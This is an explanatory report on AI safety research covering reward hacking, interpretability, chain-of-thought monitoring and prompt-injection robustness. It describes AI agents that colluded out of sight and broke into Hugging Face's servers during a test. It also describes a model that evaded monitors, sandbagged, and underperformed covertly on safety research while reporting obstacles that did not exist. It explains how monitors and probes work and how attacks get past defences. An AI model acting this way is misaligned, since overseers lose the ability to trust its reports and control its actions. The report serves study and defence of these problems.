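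*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), by two researchers at the non-profit AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reproduced the basic finding with an openly available model, Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers gave the model 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests and hints about ways to cheat. The runs that learned to cheat ended up cheating almost every time. The researchers then presented the model with unrelated scenarios, including one where it could blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system and another where it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but it did not rise in runs that never learned to cheat.

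A simple measure called inoculation prompting prevented most of this. The developer tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this exercise. Jose and Stastny's model still learned to cheat, but its misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that had not learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in a similar experiment, so the result may depend on the model.

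Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model this idea before the programming exercise by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults. The model came to describe reward hacking favourably and defended that view when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

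In this experiment, a model's stated beliefs were a poor guide to what it would learn next, which should concern anyone who relies on a written constitution. A model may state a principle and argue for it convincingly, yet still be affected by later training in ways the principle was supposed to prevent. The experiment used only one model of moderate size, and similar documents did steer the model when they introduced a new association instead of contradicting an existing one.

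Some remedies for misalignment hide it from testers. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when the code made up 90% of the mixture, misaligned answers to the standard test questions stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. When the researchers asked the same questions but told the models to format their answers like code, the rates were 25.0% and 43.3%.

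A more ordinary cue can have the same effect. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data consisted of fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. GPT-4o trained on this data gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Dubiński and colleagues found that training on 10,000 harmless conversations after the insecure code did not remove the resulting misalignment either. Inoculation prompting also left some misalignment, which prompts similar to the inoculation prompt could bring out, even if they had the opposite meaning. The remaining misalignment was generally lower when the model trained on its own outputs, which is closer to how Anthropic has used the method in production. These experiments are small and artificial, and the remedies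 did reduce misbehaviour overall, but a developer who runs only the standard questions could easily miss the misalignment that remains.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must obtain a secret string (the "flag") by exploiting one specified weakness in a program. The instructions made clear that obtaining the flag any other way would count as failure. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another.

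Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research's chief scientist later spent six days at OpenAI investigating what followed. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, breaking into its servers and obtaining some private data. Around 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

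The investigators concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, and less to steal answers. Within hours, the agents had found a general way to produce the flags. But after reading the published paper on ExploitGym, they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flags, so they looked for ways to make the cheating appear legitimate. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more emphasis on agents searching for solutions online. It also says that OpenAI's version of the scorer never made this check, and that the attack gained the agents no points.

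The agents had clear instructions, so specification was not the main failure. Many recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical, and some refused to take part for that reason. The instructions did leave one gap, though. As with the impossible refund errand, an agent with an impossible task had no way to score except by cheating. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

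The incident is better evidence of failures in reward and generalisation. OpenAI found that complex cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training had reinforced it. The company says this may have encouraged similar behaviour in the test. It also believes the unauthorised communication grew out of training that allowed agents to work in teams, where they had learned to cooperate but had not learned when to refuse.

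OpenAI now plans to reward agents for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It is also training them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. In a test OpenAI built after the incident, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt. This suggests that ordinary users faced much less risk than the incident alone implies. But OpenAI measured the reduction itself, and the protections were missing in the kind of internal use where the attack began.

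The independent investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, so that part of the explanation comes from OpenAI alone. Wijk and colleagues had too many transcripts to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although that model had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them.

### What would count as enough

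A developer would need to show that the system behaves as intended on tasks that people cannot check, which is hard to test without an answer key. One approach, known as sandwiching, uses a task that specialists can check but ordinary people cannot. For example, members of the public might use a scalable oversight method to supervise an AI system that prepares tax returns, and accountants would then mark the results. If the returns were as good as those prepared under the accountants' own supervision, the method would have passed a meaningful test.

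No one can check work that is beyond every specialist, so developers would have to extrapolate from tasks they can check. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), this requires that performance on the checkable tasks reliably predict performance on the real ones, and that both this link and the performance itself carry over from training to deployment. The paper says it is unclear whether existing oversight methods work for research tasks where even what counts as a good result is vague.

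The good behaviour also has to last, because developers keep retraining their models and replacing them with more capable ones, as OpenAI did with the models behind its dots. Jose and Stastny cite Korbak and colleagues (2026), who trained for alignment at an intermediate stage and found that the effects often did not survive later training. A serious stability test would therefore involve training the aligned model further, including on tasks where it can cheat, and then checking for misbehaviour both in ordinary conversation and in conditions that resemble that training. It would also have to account for models that behave well because they recognise the test.

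This does not require proving that a method will work for every possible AI system. Shah and colleagues plan only for capabilities that could plausibly arise over the next several increases in scale. They assume that capabilities will grow fairly gradually as developers add computing power and research effort, which would let researchers find mistaken assumptions along the way.

How much evidence is needed also depends on the stage of deployment. A customer can read a refund request that an agent has drafted, so modest evidence may be enough. An agent that prepares tax returns for people who never open them needs evidence about work its users cannot check. None of the debate experiments comes close to providing this. The strongest concerns mathematics problems with known answers, and in the one with human judges, the judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time.

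### How hard alignment is

Researchers disagree about whether improving current methods will be enough. Optimists argue that researchers keep finding failures and then ways to reduce them. In 2022 experiments, short debates did not help human judges, but by 2026 debate was protecting a judge during the training of a large model. Inoculation prompting went from research to production at Anthropic within about a year of the discovery of emergent misalignment. If abilities grow gradually, as Shah and colleagues assume, serious failures should appear first in milder forms that developers can study and correct.

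The Hugging Face incident offers some support for this view. The agents wrote openly in their reasoning about what they were doing, and OpenAI found specific causes that it could address in training. OpenAI also says that if it had been running its current monitors on the test, they would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

Pessimists believe these successes depend on people still being able to recognise bad behaviour. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that training a system to behave well does not determine what it will pursue once it has far more power, and that developers will not get a second attempt if a superhuman system turns out to be misaligned. On this view, a long record of fixing weaker models is weak evidence that a superhuman system will be aligned.

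Some experimental evidence supports the worry that oversight weakens as the gap in ability grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes work by Engels and colleagues, who measured oversight in four games as the overseen system became stronger. Debate did best at any given gap in ability, but every method's success rate fell as the gap grew. This is the most direct evidence on the question, although it comes from games and better methods might slow the decline.

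OpenAI reports that reward hacks have become more complex as its models have become more capable. Conditional misalignment shows that a remedy can stop a fault from appearing in the usual tests while leaving it in the model. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their judge and model were similar systems, and that people supervising a superhuman AI might face quite different failures.

Much of the dispute is about whether warnings will arrive in time and whether developers will act on them. The record so far is discouraging. In late May, more than a month before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not know the significance of what the team had seen. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal account by one of the investigators on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack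 a major warning shot and possibly the last one.

Gradual progress therefore helps only if companies notice the milder failures and delay their next model when necessary. OpenAI paused some of its training after the attack, and in September it scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model deceived users. Those decisions show that a developer can still respond to failures it detects, but two months of accelerated alignment work had not prevented another one. The optimists' case would be much stronger if researchers could show that oversight does not weaken as the gap in ability widens. So far, measurements by Engels and colleagues suggest that it does weaken.

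## Interpretability: checking what happens inside a model

Two refund agents could pass the same 10,000 trials for different reasons. One has learned to get the customer's approval before filing a request, while the other has learned to do whatever its reviewer rewards, which in the trials happened to be asking for approval. The developer cannot tell them apart until what they learned leads to different actions, perhaps at a store whose software hides the customer's reply from the reviewer.

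The developer could ask each agent why it waits for approval, but a deceptive agent would give the same answer as an honest one. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares this to asking people whether they are terrorists. You might learn something from how they answer, but you wouldn't rely on it.

Researchers could use evidence from inside the model to tell the two agents apart before either reached that store. Suppose they found that the second agent represents its reviewer internally whenever it decides to ask, and that it stops asking when they block this representation. The developer would then know that the trials had measured the wrong thing. Researchers can record and change any number in the network and repeat a run exactly, but the main difficulty is working out what the numbers mean.

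### Probes and sparse autoencoders

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes these activations as its input. To build one for dishonesty, a researcher might collect 1,000 passages in which the model lies and 1,000 in which it tells the truth, record the activations at one layer, and fit a weight to each number. The probe then gives a probability that a new passage is dishonest:

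p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and the function σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. The probe needs little extra computation because the model has already produced the activations.

A probe detects whatever distinguishes its training examples, which may not be what the researcher had in mind. If a probe is meant to detect lies but most of the lies it was trained on were about money, it may detect mentions of money instead. Even a probe that works on new examples shows only that the activations contain the information, which the model may not be using. The researcher also has to know what to look for and have labelled examples of it.

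Sparse autoencoders, which need no labels, address a problem that Anthropic's researchers found when they examined individual neurons, or processing units, in language models. Amodei recalls that a few neurons stood for recognisable concepts, but most responded to a jumble of unrelated ones. A network can store more concepts than it has neurons by representing each one as a combination of many neurons, which researchers call superposition.

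A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to untangle these combinations. It converts a list of activations, x, into a much longer list of feature strengths, f, and then rebuilds the activations from the features. If x̂ is the rebuilt version, a standard form of training minimises this loss:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

The reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖², is the squared difference between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. Minimizing it stops the autoencoder from discarding information, but any code that preserves the information would keep the error low, even one as tangled as the original activations. The sparsity penalty, λ Σ|fᵢ|, adds up the strengths of all the features and pushes most of them to zero, though it would push all of them to zero without the reconstruction error.

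The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. Suppose the autoencoder can rebuild some activations equally well from one feature at strength 3 or from ten features at strength 1 each. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.3 for the single feature and 1.0 for the ten, so training favours the single feature. Researchers hope this feature corresponds to one concept, and check by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

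Anthropic found more than 30 million features this way in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for hedging or hesitating and one for musical genres that express discontent. But Amodei believes even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million is at most 3% of them.

Sparse autoencoders have since done poorly in practical comparisons. In March 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that linear probes detected harmful intent in users' requests better than sparse autoencoders did, and the team gave autoencoder research a lower priority. The same year, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested autoencoders on more than 100 classification datasets, including cases with little data or unreliable labels, and found no consistent advantage over standard methods.

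In those comparisons, the researchers knew what they wanted to detect and had labelled examples. Autoencoders may still be useful to an auditor who suspects that a model is hiding something but doesn't know what, and so cannot train a probe for it.

### Tracing a computation and testing the cause

Circuit tracing follows features through the layers to see how the model gets from a question to an answer. Amodei's example is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to activate "Austin". To trace such a path, researchers replace parts of the network with a more readable approximation, calculate how much each feature contributes to later ones, and graph the strongest contributions. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, who published this example in 2025, said their graphs gave satisfying insight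 into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The graph describes the approximation, so researchers have to intervene in the real model to test whether the same features cause its behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the internal representation of Texas with that of California, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas feature had merely accompanied the calculation, the answer would have stayed the same. Researchers can also switch a feature off or strengthen it. When Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

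Interventions can also mislead. Switching off a feature may have no effect because another part of the network does the same job, and a large change may put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. Still, an intervention that changes behaviour in the predicted way is much stronger evidence than a probe's correlation.

### The "global workspace" finding

In July 2026, Anthropic published a method for finding out which concepts a model is ready to put into words, even if it never does. The paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calls it the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in the activations would change the final layer, from which the model picks its next word. They averaged this over many positions in 1,000 prompts:

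J = E[∂h_final / ∂h_layer]

Multiplying a layer's activations by J, then converting the result into word scores the way the model does, gives a ranked list of words. The averaging filters out how the model uses a concept in one particular prompt and leaves the model's general tendency to mention that concept.

For example, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The model only counted to five, but the lens also showed the words "halfway", "done", "thoughts" and "consciousness". In other tests, the lens showed that the model had noticed a bug in some code and recognised a malicious instruction hidden in search results.

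The paper argues that these representations work somewhat like the global workspace that some neuroscientists propose for the brain, a small store of information that many separate processes can use. In Anthropic's example, once "France" is in the workspace, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the workspace, Claude still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts, but struggled with more complex reasoning. The paper takes no position on whether Claude has experiences.

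The lens also gave useful evidence about misbehaving models. It showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit biases in its scoring system, and "secretly" and "trick" in one trained to write malicious code. During some alignment tests of ordinary models, it showed "fake" and "fictional", and removing those representations could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had not displayed before. So the good behaviour in those tests depended partly on the model recognising the tests, which a tester looking only at behaviour would have missed.

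However, the researchers knew what they had planted in the two misbehaving models. An auditor who sees "secretly" in the lens's output for an unfamiliar model needs to know how often the word appears for models that don't misbehave. The lens works best for concepts that correspond to a single word or piece of a word, and its output is mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. Most of a model's processing happens outside the workspace, so an unwanted behavior that needs no deliberate reasoning might never show up there. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, so outsiders can begin to check the method.

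### Searching for planted objectives

A fairer test of any method is whether people can use it to find a problem they know nothing about. In a blind auditing experiment, a red team trains a model to have a hidden objective, and blue teams try to discover it without knowing what the red team did.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran one at Anthropic in 2025. Their red team trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The team first gave the model invented documents about supposed flaws, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Then the team trained the model to exploit some of these flaws and to hide that it was doing so. The model then exploited other flaws that it had only read about.

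Four teams investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They used sparse autoencoders, conversations designed to make the model reveal the objective, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it did not find the objective.

Amodei cites this exercise as practical experience with interpretability and says some of the successful teams used it productively. But those teams could also search for the invented documents, which described the flaws in plain English. An objective that arose by accident, as reward hacking does, would leave no such documents to find. The experiment is better evidence that auditors need deep access than that they can rely on interpretability.

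Auditors did worse in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test, for instance to hide a dangerous ability. A red team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, and the auditors could not reliably tell which. Checking only the answers failed because the sandbaggers convincingly imitated a weaker model. Methods that used the models' internals were more promising, but the red team's training could make their results misleading too. Further training on the tested task restored the sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes improved the honest models as well, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

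### The chain of thought as a second window

A model's written chain of thought is much easier to read than its activations. It is also informative, because a model can do only limited computation before each word, so on a hard problem it has to write down intermediate results and build on them. If a model plans to cheat, part of the plan will often appear in the text. OpenAI reported in 2025 that models in training often wrote such plans openly, in phrases like "Let's hack", and that a second model could read the text and flag them. In later tests, OpenAI found that longer chains of thought were easier to monitor, and that reading them worked far better than monitoring only actions and outputs.

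A model may describe its own work incorrectly even when it has no reason to lie. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude added 36 and 59. One path estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When they asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as children learn at school.

Training can also make the chain of thought less informative. OpenAI confirmed in 2025 that a model penalised for incriminating thoughts can learn to hide them. Developers can avoid this by not scoring the chain of thought. In March 2026, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking could follow instructions on how to write its chain of thought only 0.3% of the time. When researchers told GPT-5.2 to avoid the word "XOR", it used the word several times, noticed the mistake and then used it four more times. OpenAI considered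 this encouraging because a model that cannot control its reasoning probably cannot disguise it.

GPT-6 Astra, released six months later, has much more control over its chain of thought. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares models on chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, a token being a word or part of one. Astra followed the instructions in 60.9% of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%. The March figure is for longer chains of thought, which are harder to control. In one test, OpenAI asked Astra to identify an official by his nickname while thinking about anything except the question. In its chain of thought, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the right answer.

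OpenAI also found that Astra's chain of thought was less revealing when nobody had told it to hide anything. Most of the decline came from shorter or nearly empty chains of thought, which left out the evidence a monitor needed. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote more, but it remained in a few tests. In one, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers to medical questions, but its written reasoning made the answers look independent of that opinion.

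In other tests, Astra was instructed to evade monitoring. It could sandbag without alerting monitors built to detect sandbagging. It also carried out sabotage in a reconstruction of OpenAI's systems, where it was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading monitors that had access only to the chain of thought. A monitor with access to everything, set to raise many alarms, caught almost all of the sabotage, but OpenAI's production system sometimes failed to treat the sabotage as urgent. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed for a task inside unrelated text, so misbehaviour that takes a lot of reasoning may still be visible.

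The likely cause is worrying because it could make chains of thought less useful simply as models become more capable. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on Astra's chain of thought, but Astra's control over it still increased during reinforcement learning as the model got better at solving problems without writing anything down. The risk depends on whether these two changes are linked, which OpenAI is still investigating. The company released Astra anyway, mainly because it did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on alignment tests. OpenAI says that if later models show similar declines, it would soon have much less confidence in its current monitoring.

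A later discovery at OpenAI shows how this can matter in real work. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes the company's account. Researchers noticed that when Astra worked on safety research, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. They then gave it matched coding tasks with different descriptions. Astra met about 16% of the hidden criteria when the work was described as improving capabilities, and about 10% when it was described as safety research.

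In most of the original sessions, the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag misalignment. Marcus Williams, an OpenAI researcher, says there is no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thinks Astra may have found the tasks dubious and avoided refusing them outright. People discovered the problem by noticing bad work and confirmed it with a controlled comparison.

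### Probes in everyday monitoring

Probes take little compute to run, so developers use them more directly in monitoring than any other interpretability method. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and probes that detect it in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so independent replication would be valuable.

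OpenAI's internal monitoring, described in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), uses probes as its first layer. When a probe flags something, an AI reviewer reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions. If the reviewer also finds the activity suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened, and the most serious cases go to a person. OpenAI sets the probes to catch as much as possible, which causes more false alarms. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking*, the reviewer also checks a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag. Each bad case it finds there suggests about 20 in all the unflagged activity.

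OpenAI includes the random sample because it is still testing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*. It sends frontier training runs and internal coding work straight to the reviewer, without using the probes. In September 2026, the system took 15 minutes to detect that a model in training had found a way to reach the internet. If training runs already skipped the probes then, a model reading transcripts detected this without the help of interpretability.

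Because serious misbehaviour is rare, most of the alarms from even an accurate detector can be false. Suppose a detector catches 99% of bad sessions and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. If the developer runs it on a million sessions, of which 1 in 10,000 is bad, it will catch about 99 bad sessions and wrongly flag about 10,000 good ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad sessions | 99 | 1 | 100 |
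| Good sessions | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All sessions | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are correct, or about 1%. In general, if s is the share of bad cases the detector catches, f the share of good cases it wrongly flags and p the share of all cases that are bad, the proportion of correct alarms is:

sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

To make about half the alarms correct in this example, the developer could either cut the false alarm rate from 1% to about 0.01% or run a second check on the flagged sessions. If the second check is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first detector's, about 98 real cases and 100 false ones will remain flagged. The second check helps much less if the same trick fools both.

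The real rate may be higher than 1 in 10,000. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses for severe misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without permission, or about 6 in 10,000. If the monitor flagged every severe case and nothing else, about 6% of the flags from the detector in the example would be correct. That is accurate enough to choose which sessions to review, but shutting down every flagged agent would stop far more good agents than bad ones.

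### Amodei's 2027 goal and release decisions

In 2025, Amodei said Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly on a dependable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, but worried that very powerful AI might arrive first.

At the end of 2026, the deadline for this goal is between a few weeks and a year away, depending on whether "by 2027" means the start or the end of that year. Researchers have made progress since he wrote. They can list some of a model's unspoken concepts, and a major developer uses probes to screen its agents. But no published result comes close to showing that these methods detect most problems reliably. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI responded to Astra's less revealing chain of thought by calling for better auditing techniques. In December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* did not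 include interpretability among the three approaches in which the company currently invests: fixed tests, observation of models in training and use, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour.

A release decision needs a different kind of accuracy from everyday monitoring. The developer is judging one model, and the serious error is to miss a hidden aim. Suppose the developer believes there is a 20% chance that the model has one, and that its audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds 75% of hidden aims, a clean result lowers the chance from 20% to about 6%. If it finds 99%, the chance falls to about 0.25%. A 6% chance might be low enough to let the refund agent draft requests that customers read, but it would be too high to give a more capable agent access to millions of bank accounts.

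A handful of planted objectives is too few to calculate such a detection rate. Researchers would need many test models, prepared by people the auditors do not know, with objectives that arise from ordinary rewards and leave no documents to search. Some models should have nothing wrong with them, to measure false alarms, and some should be trained to evade the auditors' tools. Half the auditing teams should work without access to the models' internals, so that researchers can tell whether interpretability contributed to any success.

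An audit's coverage matters as much as its accuracy. One that finds 99% of planted lies may not detect sandbagging, or aims that appear only in long tasks. The audit also has to examine the version that customers will get, because later training can change the model's internals. Until researchers have measured both coverage and accuracy, a scan that finds nothing is weak evidence that the model is safe. A scan can still give a developer good reason to delay a release if it finds a suspicious feature and an intervention confirms that the feature causes bad behaviour.

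## Robustness: behaviour under attack and in unfamiliar conditions

Even if an audit correctly finds that the refund agent has no hidden aims, the agent could send a customer's bank details to a thief because it followed an instruction on a web page.

Robustness research covers several kinds of failure. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make a model do something its developer has forbidden, such as writing a program that steals passwords. In a prompt injection, an outsider makes the system act against its user, for example by hiding an instruction in a page that an agent reads while checking a store's price-match policy. In tampering, someone who has the model's weights changes them, perhaps to stop it refusing harmful requests.

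A system can also fail when nobody is attacking it. If a store changes how it writes dates, for example, an agent might miss the deadline for a refund. In 2025, OpenAI's Operator agent bought something without the user's confirmation, although no one had tried to trick it.

Prompt injection is hard to prevent because a language model receives commands and data as one stream of text, whereas ordinary software can keep them in separate channels. When a model reads a customer's request and a store's web page, it has only its training to help it judge which parts to obey.

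### How defences work

In adversarial training, developers attack their own model, collect the attacks that succeed, and train the model to resist them. This works to the extent that future attacks resemble the ones collected.

Developers can also add classifiers, which are separate models that read the main model's inputs and outputs and block anything that looks dangerous. A classifier can be updated without retraining the main model, but it may block things the user needs. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a test of PromptGuard, a detector that discards any email or document it flags. PromptGuard stopped most of the injections in one kind of attack, but the agent finished only 16% of its users' tasks because the discarded documents contained information it needed.

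Restricted permissions, by contrast, limit the damage after an attack succeeds. The software around the refund agent might allow refunds only to the card used for the purchase, whatever the agent requests. Filtering the training data also limits what an attacker gains. If a model never learned how to make a dangerous pathogen, a jailbreak cannot extract that knowledge.

### When attackers adapt

Developers often test a defence against a fixed collection of known attacks, but a real attacker can study the defence and look for a way around it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who did this. The attack success rates originally reported for most of the defences were near zero, but these adaptive attackers beat most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

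Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, gave the attackers plenty of computing power. They tested whether the defences could be beaten and did not try to measure how much effort this would take. An ordinary fraudster would probably have less success. But the original results had shown only that the defences stopped old attacks, though readers might have assumed they showed much more.

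Training on more attacks does not always make a model more robust. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology attacked a small model, Qwen3-4B, with two automated tools, which found 7,132 and 4,282 successful attacks. They trained a copy of the model on each collection, then tried three new attacks on both copies, using 40 tasks where they knew the original model was vulnerable. In the worst case, attackers hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 tasks and the other copy in 11.

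The larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four setups. The researchers suspect that the tools mostly reworded a few tricks. A company that advertises thousands of successful test attacks may therefore have tested only a few tricks.

The same researchers built a system that rewards an attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Off-the-shelf attacks then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who revised their injections about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 hard tasks. The trained agent also completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before, so better security does not have to make an agent less useful. The models were small, however, and Help Net Security cautions that 40 tasks is a small test.

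### Why the number of attempts matters

A success rate for attacks means little unless the tester also gives the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

Here 1 − p is the chance that one attempt fails, and (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k attempts fail.

| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
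|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | almost 100% |

An attacker who can try 100 times will probably get past a defence that stops 99% of attacks. To keep the attacker's chance of success below 1% over 1,000 attempts, the developer would need a defence that fails only about once in 100,000 attempts.

Real attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from the security firm Gray Swan, whose strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts were independent, a 4.7% success rate per attempt would give 38% with ten and 99% with 100.

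Differences between situations can explain such a gap. Suppose an injection always fools the refund agent at 5 stores out of 100 and never fools it at the other 95. An attacker who picks a store at random succeeds 5% of the time, and repeating the same injection at that store 99 more times doesn't raise that chance, so the formula greatly overstates the danger.

The single-attempt success rate can also understate the danger. An attacker who learns from each failure may be more likely to succeed on the hundredth attempt than on the first. Once an injection works, the attacker can leave it on a popular web page, where it may hijack thousands of customers' agents on the same day. Developers therefore need to measure the risk over many attempts by attackers who adapt, rather than infer it from the single-attempt rate.

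How often attacks succeed also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Given 200 attempts, attackers succeeded at least once 78.6% of the time without extra safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them.

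Few companies publish enough data for these comparisons. VentureBeat compared the safety documents for models available in spring 2026 and found that Anthropic reported how often attacks succeeded over different numbers of attempts, while OpenAI gave a single score based on known attacks. Google published no prompt-injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

The best results improved considerably during 2026. On another Gray Swan test, attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time against Claude Opus 5 with one attempt and 2.0% within 15, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). Within 15 attempts, they succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, barely below its predecessor's 20.8%. So a more capable model is not necessarily much harder to hijack. The figures come from Anthropic's report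 on Opus 5, and the company has an interest in the comparison.

Anthropic also reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. That is encouraging, but if attacks succeeded in 1% of such scenarios, there would still be none in about 27% of tests this size. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* notes that OpenAI acknowledged the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved.

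Success rates also don't measure how much harm an attack does. A jailbreak that produces a rude poem counts the same as one that produces working malware. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, has released a first framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks that bypass cybersecurity safeguards.

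### Reliability when nobody is attacking

Average accuracy doesn't show whether an agent's failures are predictable. Suppose two refund agents each succeed on 60% of errands. The first always succeeds at six stores out of ten and always fails at the other four, so the developer can send customers of those four stores to a human assistant. The second succeeds 60% of the time at every store, so the developer can't predict which customers will need help.

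Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured such differences. They drew on aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people, and divided reliability into four parts:

- Consistency is whether the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is whether it still succeeds after harmless changes, such as a reworded instruction or a tool that briefly stops working. The researchers left deliberate attacks out.
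- Predictability is whether its stated confidence shows when it will fail.
- Safety is how often it breaks rules and how much harm results.

For each task, they calculated the consistency of outcomes as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The first refund agent scores 1 at every store because p is always 1 or 0, while the second scores 0.04.

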